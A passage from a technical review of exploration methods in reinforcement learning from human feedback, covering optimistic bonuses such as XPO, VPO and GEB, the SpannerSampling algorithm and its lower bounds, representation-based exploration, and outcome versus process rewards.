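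That objection seems too strong. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, include the calibration term in VPO's objective from the start and explain that it is there to remove the free constant. For any fixed calibration distribution, one can shift the true rewards to average zero without changing any label or optimal policy. The difficulty with rejected responses is that their distribution changes with the policy. The cancellation proof is sound for a bonus without calibration and is a good reason to include calibration, but it doesn't show that optimistic bonuses fail in general.

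The result has more force for other penalties. If developers replace the usual KL penalty with the forward KL divergence, which averages log(π_ref/π) over the starting model's responses, the uncalibrated bonus becomes

E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))], with y drawn from π_ref

This bonus is the negative of the forward KL divergence, so it reaches its maximum of zero only when the policy equals the starting model. Maximising it therefore pulls the policy back towards that model. A penalty based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, gives a bonus that is maximised at the same point. Under both penalties, the bonus meant to encourage exploration discourages it further.

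### The general exploratory bonus

Li and colleagues define an optimistic bonus as one that favours responses more the rarer they are under the model that generates the data. They use the starting model to represent that data. Under the usual KL penalty, their general exploratory bonus (GEB) is the average of a decreasing function of π(y) over responses from the starting model. They test −π(y), 1/π(y) and arctanh(1 − π(y)), up to constants. XPO's −log π(y) also belongs to this family.

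All these bonuses directly lower the probability of responses, in proportion to how often the starting model writes them. Common responses therefore lose the most, and rare ones gain by comparison. But the bonus does not favor good rare responses over bad ones, and in training it is computed only on sampled responses.

How much a rare response gains therefore depends on where the lost probability goes. Suppose first that every response has its own adjustable score. Suppressing a response that had a probability of 10% then raises a rare response's probability by at most about 11% of its previous value. To make a one-in-a-million response a thousand times as likely, training would have to suppress responses that together hold 99.9% of the probability. Training can do this easily in the two-response problem, where a single response holds nearly all the probability, but it has no realistic chance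 when the probability is spread over billions of different texts.

One of Li and colleagues' experiments is close to the easy case. It has 1,000 options with separate scores, and the starting policy rarely picks the best one. Over 5,000 updates of 64 draws each, DPO settled on an inferior option, while all three versions of GEB found the best one. With 320,000 draws and only 1,000 options, training has ample opportunity to suppress the common options one by one.

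A language model computes the scores of all responses from the same weights, so lowering the probability of one standard proof also changes the probabilities of other responses. Probability might move to a different method of proof, to the same proof in different words, or to a longer version of it. Only the first would be useful exploration, and the mathematics of the bonus doesn't determine which will happen.

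### Results on chat responses

For the main tests, Li and colleagues trained two models, Mistral-Instruct and the Llama 3 model from the XPO experiment, in three rounds, with a reward model as the judge. They then sampled 64 responses to each held-out prompt and calculated the win rate against the model before training. The results below are for the usual KL penalty.

| Method | Win rate, Mistral | Win rate, Llama 3 |
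|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.42% | 73.11% |
| SELM | 77.56% | 74.19% |
| XPO | 79.71% | 72.40% |
| VPO | 78.57% | 71.61% |
| GEB with −π | 81.00% | 74.34% |
| GEB with 1/π | 80.00% | 74.76% |
| GEB with arctanh(1 − π) | 79.71% | 74.98% |

Five repeated runs support the improvement over DPO. On Mistral, DPO averaged 77.5% and the −π version 80.6%, with standard deviations of about one point. On Llama 3, the gains were between 1 and 1.7 points, and the gain for the −π version was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues report repeated runs only for DPO and GEB, so the evidence that GEB beats XPO is thin. They also tried several weights for the bonus and reported the best result, while plain DPO has no such weight to tune.

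It is less clear that the gains come from exploration. Distinct-n measures diversity as the share of n-word sequences in a set of texts that are distinct. Among the responses sampled in the last round, the share of distinct four-word sequences was 84.18% for DPO and between 84.20% and 84.48% for GEB. The −π version, which had the highest win rate on Mistral, scored slightly below DPO on two-word and three-word sequences. These scores show no sign of a large change in diversity, though distinct-n can miss differences in ideas, since two proofs by different methods may share most of their phrases.

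Li and colleagues also show that the models trained with GEB wrote more responses that were improbable under the starting model. The bonus is meant to do this, but part of the shift could come from length, since longer responses are less probable unless one averages over tokens. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, found that XPO and their own bonus made responses slightly longer. The average length on AlpacaEval 2 was 2,257 for DPO, 2,346 for XPO and 2,358 for their method. They attribute this to the bonus, because writing more is an easy way to make the penalised responses less likely.

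Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to the rejected response in each pair, which makes it look more like ordinary preference training, because DPO already lowers the probability of rejected responses. This restriction raised the win rate of the −π version on Mistral from 79.78% to 81.00%. They argue that rejected responses lie in regions of low probability, but both responses in a pair come from the same sampling step, and losing a comparison doesn't make a response rare. Most of the gain over DPO, which scored 78.42% on Mistral, remains when the bonus covers both responses, but the final 1.2 points come from an additional push against responses that the judge disliked.

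### Results on problems the model failed twice

In the experiment that comes closest to testing discovery, Li and colleagues took about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed the 5,000 that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, had solved within two attempts. They trained on the other 12,000, using pairs of one correct and one wrong response, as judged by an automatic checker. The table shows pass@16 on three test sets. Pass@16 is the share of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled responses is correct.

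| Training | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 89.80% | 57.78% | 23.23% |
| GEB with 1/π | 93.00% | 65.78% | 29.48% |

The other two versions of GEB did nearly as well. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is about two problems. The eight-point gain on OlympiadBench is more substantial.

Every training pair included a correct response, which a bonus cannot supply because it only adjusts the probabilities of text someone has already obtained. Li and colleagues don't say where the correct responses came from. They may have drawn more samples from Qwen until one was correct, in which case Qwen could already produce correct responses and the extra sampling found them. The correct responses may instead have come from a stronger model or a person, in which case the experiment measures how well the policy learns from outside help.

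Two failed attempts are also weak evidence that a solution is rare. A problem that the model solves 10% of the time has an 81% chance of passing the filter, and the model has about the same chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Even a problem that it solves half the time has a 25% chance of passing. The 12,000 problems probably range from moderately difficult to some that Qwen almost never solves, and the test scores can't be used to tell which of them the bonus helped with.

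The comparison also leaves out Qwen's pass@16 before training, so it is unclear whether GEB's bonus widened the set of problems the model can solve. DPO could instead have reduced the variety of the model's solutions, and GEB could have scored higher than DPO by preventing some of that loss.

### Large rewards and uninformative labels

The XPO guarantee has no exp(1/β) factor, but it still has a factor of exp(2 · R_max). Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the number of labels needed for a given error grows as exp(4 · R_max). This factor is about 55 when R_max = 1 and about 2 × 10^17 when R_max = 10. Earlier guarantees for preference learning have a similar exponential factor, and Xie and colleagues regarded it as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

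The reason is that the learner gets very little information from a lopsided comparison. Suppose an ordinary response has a reward of 0, a good one has 8 and an excellent one has 10. The good one loses to the ordinary one about once in 3,000 comparisons, and the excellent one about once in 22,000, so telling the good and excellent responses apart this way takes thousands of labels. When the two are compared directly, the excellent one wins 88% of the time, and a few dozen labels are enough. Chen and colleagues point out that large reward gaps are natural for questions with a single correct answer, where one response is almost certain to be preferred.

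XPO has this difficulty because one response in every pair comes from the starting model. As the policy improves, it wins nearly every comparison and learns less from each. Li and Yan base a proof on the example with three responses. Their starting model gives each of the two better responses a probability of 1/κ, where κ can be very large. If one response always comes from the starting model, training can remain short of the optimum for min(κ, ½ · exp(R_max)) rounds. With rewards up to 10 and κ of a million, that is about 11,000 rounds. The proof guarantees a shortfall of only 0.01, and only with a probability of at least 1/64, but it shows that the exponential dependence on R_max isn't just a product of loose analysis.

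Drawing both responses from the current policy isn't a safe alternative when there is a bonus. Li and Yan's other example has rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and a starting model that writes all three responses equally often. Coverage is easy here, since two draws include the good response 56% of the time. But suppose VPO calibrates its rewards mainly on the good response and the first pair misses it. The bonus then raises the estimated rewards of the two poor responses relative to the good one, so the policy draws those two, and comparing them gives no information about how either compares with the good response. With probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least ½ below the optimum for ½ · exp(R_max/β) rounds, or about 11,000 at R_max = 1 and β = 0.1. The example depends on an unlucky calibration, which VPO makes less likely by calibrating on rejected responses.

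Both groups propose replacing the fixed opponent with one that improves. Chen and colleagues train in stages. Within a stage, one response in each pair comes from a fixed opponent, and the resulting policy becomes the opponent in the next stage. Even a poor opponent lets the policy improve by a constant amount of reward, so about R_max stages produce an opponent good enough for informative comparisons. They also apply optimism to the probability of beating the opponent instead of to the reward, and a probability can't exceed 1. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this change of target as the basis of a later line of work.

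The number of preference labels that Chen and colleagues' method needs grows as R_max^7, which is ten million at R_max = 10. The proof assumes a very small β and preference probabilities that are linear in a list of known features, though an appendix extends it to more general models. Although the theoretical bounds differ enormously, the measured win rates were within a point of each other after three rounds of training on Llama 3. On held-out prompts, their method won 73.3% of comparisons, against 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO.

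Li and Yan compare each policy with the one before it, and also use the latest policy for calibration. Their bound is polynomial in R_max but also in the number of possible responses, and it covers only a single prompt. For text, that number can be 10^500, so the bound is still impossibly large. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, use the same pairing of current and previous policies and extend optimism to a broad family of penalties. The total shortfall over T rounds grows only with log T, but they assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the exponential dependence on the reward range is hidden in a constant.

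Other recent theory drops the bonus. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyses a learner that samples from the best policy under its current reward estimates, and notes that optimistic bonuses usually require much more computation. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) improves the analysis and finds that the total shortfall grows roughly as η · exp(2η) · (log T)², where η corresponds to 1/β. Such a learner can succeed because the KL penalty also limits how much probability any response can lose, so the policy keeps sampling responses that the starting model produced reasonably often.

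The guarantee for greedy sampling doesn't contradict the failure of online DPO in the two-response problem. Its factor η · exp(2η) is about 7 at β = 1 but about five billion at β = 0.1. With a strong penalty, the policy has to stay close to the starting model, so ordinary sampling is enough. With a weak penalty, the guarantee allows the kind of long wait that Xie and colleagues constructed.

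## Finding one hidden good response: label cost and sampling cost

The guarantee for XPO limits the number of labels, but not the number of responses the learner must generate or the time needed to compute each new policy. Foster and colleagues count labels and generated responses separately. In addition to their lower bound on the number of generated responses, they give an algorithm that needs few labels.

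### A learner that can only sample

In their framework, the learner knows which responses are possible, but not how likely the starting model is to write each one. It can access the model only through a sampling oracle, which answers one fixed kind of request so that theorists can count the requests. With the weak oracle, the learner submits a prompt and receives one response drawn from the starting model. With the strong oracle, it also chooses a setting θ of the trainable parameters, and the response comes from the policy with that setting. Both oracles also return the response's features, a list of d numbers written φ(y), but the learner gets no information about the features of responses it hasn't drawn.

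The policies have the form

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β)

where ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ is the sum of the features weighted by θ. If the true reward is such a sum, with weights θ*, then π_θ* is the optimal policy π*. Foster and colleagues call this class linear softmax policies.

The learner requests labels separately. Each label is a score for one response, such as a proof checker might give, rather than a comparison between two. Foster and colleagues show that their algorithm also works with comparisons if it uses a different reward-fitting step, but the number of labels then grows by a factor of exp(R_max).

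Online DPO labels every response it draws, so the number of labels and the number of samples can both be as large as the coverage coefficient. Another algorithm could draw many responses and label only a few of them.

### One prompt and one hidden response

The lower bound comes from a problem much like the example of y*. It has one prompt and Y possible responses. The starting model writes an ordinary response with probability 1 − p and a hidden one with probability p. It never writes any of the others, but the learner doesn't know which of the Y − 1 responses besides the ordinary one is hidden. The hidden response has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. The ordinary response's feature vector is zero, and the hidden response's is a unit vector θ* in a random direction.

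With the strong oracle, the learner can try to make the hidden response more likely before it has ever seen it. Under parameters θ, its probability is

p · exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β))

Choosing θ = θ* would give the optimal policy, but every draw of the ordinary response returns a list of zeros, so the learner has nothing to guide its choice. When there are many features, a random θ is usually nearly perpendicular to θ*. With 10,000 features, the overlap ⟨θ, θ*⟩ is typically about 0.01 in size, which at β = 0.05 changes the hidden response's probability by a factor of only about 1.2. The learner can either keep guessing θ or draw from the starting model until the hidden response appears, which takes about 1/p draws.

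Theorem 2.1 makes this precise for R_max = 1. Consider any algorithm that comes within ¼ of the best objective value, with probability at least ¾, on every problem whose coverage coefficient is at most C*. It needs either at least Y/8 labels or at least

c · min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C* }

samples, where c is a fixed constant.

The exception for Y/8 labels covers an algorithm that skips sampling and submits candidates for labelling one by one. Each guess is right with probability 1/(Y − 1), so this works only if the learner can label a sizeable share of all possible responses, which is impossible with 10^500 possible sequences.

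In this problem, a learner that samples needs almost no labels. It can ignore the ordinary responses, which all have the same features, and request a label only when a response with new features appears. One score is then enough to tell whether that response is good. If the labels were comparisons instead, the hidden response would beat the ordinary one 73% of the time, so a few dozen judgements of the same pair would be enough. Only the number of samples the learner needs depends on p.

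The argument behind the bound is stronger than the two exponential terms in the minimum suggest. The term exp(1/(2β)) is about 22,000 at β = 0.05, far below the million draws needed to find y*. It appears because the proof keeps p large enough for the hidden response to be worth at least ½ on the penalised objective. Missing y* at β = 0.05 lowers that objective by 0.31, so the same argument applies to y* if the required accuracy is 0.1 instead of ¼.

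The term exp(β²d/2) accounts for lucky guesses at θ. With 4,096 features, a plausible width for a model with several billion parameters, it is only 167 at β = 0.05. But a guess counts as lucky here if its overlap is above β, and an overlap of β multiplies the probability of y* by less than three. On average, blind guesses multiply that probability by at most about 1.05, so the learner would still need hundreds of thousands of draws.

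A more serious limitation of the lower bound is that it assumes the oracle doesn't reveal probabilities. Foster and colleagues warn that the bound may be harder to prove if the oracle does reveal them, and in their own construction it fails. The probability of the ordinary response under π_θ depends on ⟨θ, θ*⟩, so a learner that could read that probability exactly could solve for ⟨θ, θ*⟩. After d well-chosen settings of θ, it would know θ* and could draw the hidden response almost at once. This shortcut needs the strong oracle, because with the weak oracle the probabilities never change with θ and the learner still needs about 1/p draws to find the hidden response.

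### How SpannerSampling spends labels

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses only the weak oracle. It begins by collecting a small set of labelled pairs, called a spanner because their feature differences cover the directions that matter. For each prompt, the algorithm draws up to T_span pairs of responses from the starting model. It computes the difference φ between the two feature lists in each pair, and then a novelty score:

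√(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ), where Σ = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over the pairs already labelled

The matrix Σ records how well the labelled pairs have covered each direction. If φ has length 1 and is at right angles to every labelled pair, the score is 1/√λ. After n labelled pairs in exactly that direction, the score is at most 1/√(λ + n). The algorithm requests labels only when the score exceeds a threshold ν, and then moves on to the next prompt. Two rewordings of one answer usually have similar features, so their difference φ is small and the algorithm requests no labels for them.

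Few pairs can pass this test, because each pair that passes makes its own direction less novel and there are only d dimensions. A standard inequality limits the number that pass to roughly 2d/ν², times a logarithm, however many pairs the algorithm draws. T_span can therefore be in the millions without requiring more labels.

T_span must be much larger than C_cov to keep the share of unfamiliar responses under the target policy small. Suppose one in T_span of the pairs the starting model generates still points in a new direction. A response can be up to C_cov times as likely under the target policy as under the starting model, so up to C_cov/T_span of the target's responses could still be unfamiliar.

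In each round of the second phase, the algorithm fits θ to all the labelled reward differences by least squares. It draws a comparison response y′ from the starting model and gives every other response a provisional reward relative to y′. That reward is ⟨θ, φ⟩ when the pair's novelty score is at most ν, and zero otherwise.

This truncation treats an uncertain response as exactly as good as y′, whereas optimism would treat it as better. Foster and colleagues choose ν so that the remaining reward estimates are off by at most about β. Rewards enter the policy as exp(r/β), so an error of up to β changes a response's weight by at most a factor of e. Without truncation, a bad early estimate of θ could favour responses that the starting model almost never produces, and drawing one could take far more than C_cov attempts.

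The algorithm samples from the resulting policy by rejection. It draws a batch from the starting model to estimate the normalising constant, then draws again and accepts each response with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the provisional reward. It obtains labels for the accepted response and for y′, adds them to the data and starts the next round. At the end it returns a policy chosen at random from all the rounds.

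### What the guarantee costs for y*

To come within ε of the best objective value, SpannerSampling needs the following numbers of labels and samples, leaving out constants and logarithms:

labels: R_max² · d² / (β · min{ε, β})

samples: C_cov · (R_max²/β²) · labels²

The table compares these costs with those of the two earlier methods, for R_max = 1 and ε no larger than β.

| Method | Labels | Samples |
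|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Can be as many as C_cov | Same as labels |
| XPO, with scores as labels | d²/ε² | No efficient way known to compute the policies |
| SpannerSampling | d²/(β · ε) | C_cov · labels²/β² |

At β = 0.05, the coverage coefficient for y* is about 998,000. If y* were ten times rarer, the coefficient would rise to 9.8 million. The sampling bound would grow by about the same factor, and the label bound would stay the same. At β = 0.1, missing y* makes so little difference that the algorithm can meet any reasonable target without finding it.

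The abstract's claim that SpannerSampling matches the lower bound refers to the dependence on C_cov. With 10,000 labels at β = 0.05, the sampling bound is about 4 × 10^16, while the lower bound is at most about a million. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the other factors can be reduced.

The returned policy also filters the starting model's responses each time it is used, which takes on the order of C_cov draws per answer. With the constants in the proof and 1,000 rounds in the second phase, a single response would take about two billion draws, nearly all of them rejected or used to estimate the normalising constant. The policy usually returns y*, but the starting model still produces it only once in a million attempts. Training a policy to imitate the filtered answers could avoid this repeated sampling. Foster and colleagues use such an imitation step in one of their proofs.

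### Changing only the training objective

XPO and the other bonus methods keep the sampling procedure unchanged and change what the policy learns. Foster and colleagues ask whether any method of this kind could match SpannerSampling. They call an algorithm proper if every response it labels is a fresh draw from π_θ for some θ. A proper algorithm may choose θ in any way, with any loss function, but it can't draw a million responses and label only the one that looks new.

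Theorem 4.1 states that no proper algorithm can do both of the following, if a certain assumption about computational hardness holds:

- use a number of labels that is polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the allowed chance of failure
- keep its samples and running time polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ

SpannerSampling does both, because C_cov never exceeds exp(1/β) when R_max = 1.

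The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the features. The starting model nearly always writes an uninformative response and spreads the remaining probability, exp(−1/β), evenly over m rare responses. Each rare response represents a clause, which lists required positions for up to k of d switches, and θ represents the positions of all the switches. A rare response gains the full factor of exp(1/β) only if θ meets every requirement in its clause. If θ satisfies a share s of the clauses, the rare responses get a total probability of roughly s.

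A proper algorithm can draw enough samples to read all the clauses. It could then choose θ to satisfy any one of them, but the matching response would have a probability of only about 1/m. To see informative responses within a small label budget, it has to find a θ that satisfies many clauses at once. This is the Max-k-DNF problem, which is NP-hard. Until the algorithm solves it approximately, it uses nearly all its labels on the uninformative response. SpannerSampling avoids this problem by drawing rare responses from the starting model and labelling them directly.

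The hardness assumption is the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is false. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the original hypothesis in 1999. It was that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of a group of switches satisfies every rule on a list, where each rule involves three switches. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the original hypothesis. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that OpenAI verified the result with Lean, a program that checks proofs, and that Impagliazzo and Paturi helped prepare a more readable version.

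The refutation also covers the randomised version. Szeider explains in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is deterministic, and a deterministic algorithm is a special case of a randomised one. Foster and colleagues measure a 3-SAT problem by its number of clauses instead of switches, but this makes no difference because n clauses mention at most 3n switches.

Theorem 4.1 is therefore still a valid implication, but its premise is false, so it no longer rules anything out. The refutation doesn't provide an efficient proper algorithm, though. The reduction in the proof still holds, so a proper algorithm with few labels and a short running time would give a fast way to approximate Max-k-DNF.

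A weaker assumption might be enough to restore the theorem. When a fixed share of the clauses can be satisfied together, the reduction's running time grows roughly like d raised to a multiple of log d. Many subexponential functions grow much faster, so a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't show that the clause problem can be solved that quickly. Using the weaker assumption would require reworking the final step of the proof, which shows that even approximate solutions are hard to find.

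The refutation has no practical effect on bonus methods. Szeider calculates that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that a computer could store. Theorem 2.1 is also unaffected, because it is about the number of oracle calls and doesn't rely on any assumption about computational hardness.

Even before the refutation, Theorem 4.1 covered fewer methods than the phrase "training-time interventions" suggests. It applies only to methods that label whatever the trained policy writes. Like infomax selection, a method that trained with an exploration bonus and also picked the responses to label from a large pool would not be covered.

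### Limits of the linear assumption

The theory assumes that features are fixed and rewards are linear in them, which corresponds to a language model in which only the last layer is trained. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that post-training behaves approximately like this, and they describe extending the theory to general nonlinear models as perhaps the most important open question.

The novelty test depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are linear in the features. If they are, the learner can already predict the difference in reward for a pair whose feature difference combines familiar directions, so the pair needs no label. This assumption may not hold for a real model's internal representation. A correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign may have nearly identical features, and the algorithm would then leave the pair unlabelled.

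The label bound is also large for realistic numbers of features. When Foster and colleagues apply the algorithm to text, they allow separate weights at each of the H token positions, which changes d² in the bound to d²H². With 4,096 features, 100 tokens and β = ε = 0.05, the bound is about 7 × 10^13 labels, ignoring constant factors. This is a worst-case upper limit, so fewer labels may be enough in practice, but the bound guarantees that few are needed only when a small number of features determines the reward.

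A model that writes one token at a time also generally can't represent the optimal policy in the same linear form. The optimal probability for the first token depends on the average of exp(r/β) over every possible continuation, which needn't be a simple function of the first token's features. This is why SpannerSampling works only with samples from the starting model. Under a further assumption that removes this difficulty, a token-level version can replace C_cov with a much smaller coefficient.

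Finally, the hidden-response problem has no intermediate steps, because no common response shares any features with the good one. Theorem 2.1 concerns algorithms that must work on every problem in the class, so it allows for easier cases, such as a y* that combines three choices that each improve a response. SpannerSampling can't take full advantage of these cases. It may learn the value of each choice from common responses, but it always samples from the starting model, so it still needs a single sample that contains all three.

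### Representation-based exploration

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, turned the novelty test into a practical method, RepExp. They sampled 6,400 responses to each question, or 8,192 for questions from the mathematics competition AIME 2025. They represented each response by the model's last hidden layer, averaged over its tokens, centred and compressed to 512 numbers. RepExp picks one response at random and then repeatedly adds the response with the highest novelty score relative to those already chosen. An automatic checker tests the chosen responses in order until it finds a correct one.

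The baseline checks responses from the same pool in random order. If c of the N responses are correct, it needs (N + 1)/(c + 1) checks on average to find one, or about 3,200 when only one of 6,400 is correct. A good ordering can therefore avoid many checks without generating more responses.

For Qwen2.5-14B, RepExp roughly halved the number of checks on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of programming problems and an arithmetic puzzle called Game of 24. The gains were largest on hard questions, reaching a factor of three for Phi-4 on the hardest Game of 24 puzzles. Stronger models generally benefited more, while the smallest Qwen model gained nothing or did worse, as one would expect if weaker models have less informative features. RepExp also did not help when Tuyls and colleagues drew the pool at a high temperature. They suspect that incoherent responses look novel without being correct.

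The largest reduction in checks came from a test on proteins. A generative model wrote 2,048 sequences for each prompt, and a second model judged whether each would fold into a plausible structure. Finding a plausible sequence took 240.3 checks on average in random order and 6.7 with RepExp. The second model stood in for laboratory work, so the result shows how the method could reduce the number of expensive tests, but not that the proteins would work.

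In all these tests, RepExp needs fewer checks than plain sampling, but both methods choose from the same pool and would solve the same questions if the checker tested every response in it. A pool of 6,400 has a 0.64% chance of containing a response that the model produces once in a million samples. Tuyls and colleagues state that selection saves no computation compared with ordinary sampling. RepExp makes sense when a check requires a laboratory experiment or an expert's time, but hardly when a program can check an answer in a fraction of a second.

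Tuyls and colleagues also used novelty during training, where it can change what the model writes. They added a small bonus for novel responses to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In the 2026 conference version, the model trained with the bonus matched ordinary GRPO's pass@256 with 5.6 times fewer samples on MATH, a set of competition problems, 13.4 times fewer on the easier GSM8K and 3.2 times fewer on AIME 2024. It also did at least as well as the starting model when both had many attempts, while the model trained with ordinary GRPO did worse.

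The responses were also less probable under the starting model, which Tuyls and colleagues take as a sign that training did more than make existing behaviour more reliable. But they scored one response per question, whether or not it was correct, so part of the shift could come from unusual wrong answers.

Tuyls and colleagues sampled eight responses per group and gave no bonus when all eight were wrong, because they found that giving one hurt performance. This limits how much the bonus can do for a response like y*. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of its groups are entirely wrong. Without the bonus, the eight rewards in such a group are equal and GRPO learns nothing from it. The bonus therefore acts only on prompts where the model has already found a correct answer, and any progress on the others has to come from generalisation.

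## Feedback on partial responses

An outcome reward scores only the finished response. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, it gives the same score to a proof that failed in its last line and a proof that failed in its first. A process reward scores each step as the model writes it, so training can reinforce a good beginning even when the rest goes wrong. In theory this greatly reduces the sampling needed to find a rare response, but it requires a judge that can recognise a good beginning.

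### One correct response and a reward at the end

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) compares the two kinds of reward in a simplified language model. Each prompt has exactly one correct response of H tokens from a vocabulary of K. As in the theory of Foster and colleagues, training changes only the last layer's weights θ, which turn fixed features of each partial response into next-token scores. The task is learnable under a margin condition, which requires that some weight vector of length 1 score the correct next token at least γ above every other token whenever the response so far is correct.

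Training uses policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO. After a response y with reward r, the update is

θ ← θ + η · r · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

where η is the step size and the gradient is the direction that makes y more likely. The outcome reward is 1 if all H tokens are correct and 0 otherwise. A wrong response therefore leaves the weights unchanged, however close it came.

Suppose the starting model writes the correct response with probability α. A learner that sees the correct response after every mistake makes only about 1/γ² mistakes in total, leaving out logarithms. With an outcome reward, it has to find that response by sampling, which takes about 1/α attempts per mistake. To bring its error rate down to ε, it also has to work through about 1/(γ²ε) prompts and check at least one response to each. Altogether it needs about

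(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, each of which checks one response. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is about 12,000 queries when α is 1% and 100 million when α is one in a million.

Because α varies between prompts, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define a likelihood quantile. For an error rate ε, it is the largest α such that a correct response has probability α or less on at most a fraction ε of prompts. Suppose a correct response has probability above 1% on 95% of prompts and 10^−20 on the rest. The likelihood quantile at ε = 10% is then at least 1%, so training can reach a 10% error rate with relatively few queries. At ε = 1% it is 10^−20, and reaching a 1% error rate could take more than 10^20 queries.

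Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that in the worst case no algorithm with outcome rewards can do much better. If the starting model does no better than chance on the hard prompts, the correct response has a probability of K^−H, and the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with length. They describe such responses as outside the starting model's support, although the model gives them a probability above zero. This barrier arises because the learner almost never sees a success. It is separate from the cap of exp(R_max/β), which comes from a KL penalty that their training objective doesn't have.

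Better pre-training doesn't remove the barrier in the worst case. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, any pre-training method can leave a share ε of prompts at chance level. With somewhat more examples, ordinary pre-training already reaches an error rate of about ε, and outcome rewards add little. In real models, many prompts lie between these two cases and have a manageable 1/α.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu ran a synthetic experiment with prompts from 32 clusters and correct responses of 128 tokens each. After initial training on labelled examples, the correct response had a probability below 10^−12 in four of the clusters. They then ran 4,000 updates with 1,024 responses each. With outcome rewards, the model made no progress on those four clusters, and the overall error levelled off. With process rewards, the average probability of a correct response in those clusters rose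 and the overall error kept falling.

The failure of outcome rewards was to be expected. About 512,000 of the responses were for the four difficult clusters, and at the initial probabilities the expected number of successes among them was less than one millionth. Prompts from different clusters also shared almost no features, so learning from one cluster could help little with another. A real model may learn more about hard problems from easy ones.

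They also estimated the likelihood quantile of Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems, before and after post-training. The estimate was zero for the hardest problems in both versions. But they drew only 64 responses per problem, and a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of producing no correct response in 64 attempts.

### A check after every token

The process reward in this model is 1 whenever all the tokens so far are correct. The learner first tries a complete response. If that fails, it draws candidates for the first token until one receives a reward of 1, keeps that token and moves on to the second.

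Suppose the correct response has 20 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.1. The model then produces the complete correct response once in 10^20 attempts on average. With a check after every token, each position takes ten tries on average, so the learner needs about 200 tries in all.

The token-level likelihood quantile is defined like the ordinary one, but it uses the smallest next-token probability along the correct response instead of the probability of the whole response. If its value is a, the number of reward queries is about

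(H/a + 1/ε) / γ²

The number of tries needed to find one response now grows linearly with its length. The table shows the average number for a 20-token response. A try is a complete response in the middle column and a single token in the last.

| Probability of the correct token | Check only at the end | Check after every token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at every position | 10^20 | 200 |
| 0.1 at 19 positions, one in a million at the other | 10^25 | About a million |
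| 1 in 100,000 at every position | 10^100 | 2 million |

The last row is for uniform guessing from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Even a model with no relevant knowledge could find the response this way if a computer program did the checking. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu draw half of their candidates uniformly from the vocabulary, so that no token takes more than about 2K tries on average. This works only because the vocabulary is small enough to guess from. If each step is a sentence or a lemma, there are far too many possibilities, so the model must give the correct step an appreciable probability.

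Feedback on partial responses can shorten the search for y*, the one-in-a-million response, but how much depends on why y* is rare. If y* requires three choices with a probability of 1% each, checking after each choice shortens the search to about 300 tries. If a single step accounts for all of its rarity, the search still takes about a million tries.

Process rewards of this kind widen the set of responses that training can find, but the information comes from the checker. A checker that is always right effectively lets the learner read off the correct answer one token at a time. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's setting, pre-training followed by process rewards doesn't outperform the best supervised training on the same number of labelled responses.

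### Resuming from a partial response

An algorithm by Foster and colleagues similarly reduces the number of samples needed, but uses feedback only on finished responses. It is a multi-turn version of SpannerSampling that explores at each token or step instead of over whole responses. How much it must sample depends on token-level coverage, the largest ratio between the next-token probabilities of the target policy and the starting model, over all positions and partial responses. For responses of H tokens, this ratio can be at most 2 even when the ratio for whole responses is 2^H, which is about 10^30 for 100 tokens.

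The algorithm can resume sampling from partial responses it has already visited. Once it has a partial response with the first unusual choice, it can look for the second without drawing the first again. It keeps a collection of partial responses with informative features and fits the policy for the last position first, then works backward. The numbers of labels and samples it needs are polynomial in the response length, the number of features and the token-level coverage. Foster and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept because the polynomials are much worse than those for SpannerSampling.

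The algorithm doesn't need a judge of partial responses if the optimal next-token probabilities have the linear softmax form after every possible beginning, good or bad. The value of a beginning then has a simple relation to its features, so the algorithm can infer that value from the rewards of finished responses. This result is compatible with the exponential barrier because the margin condition is a weaker assumption that only concerns correct beginnings.

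### Compact states in place of the full history

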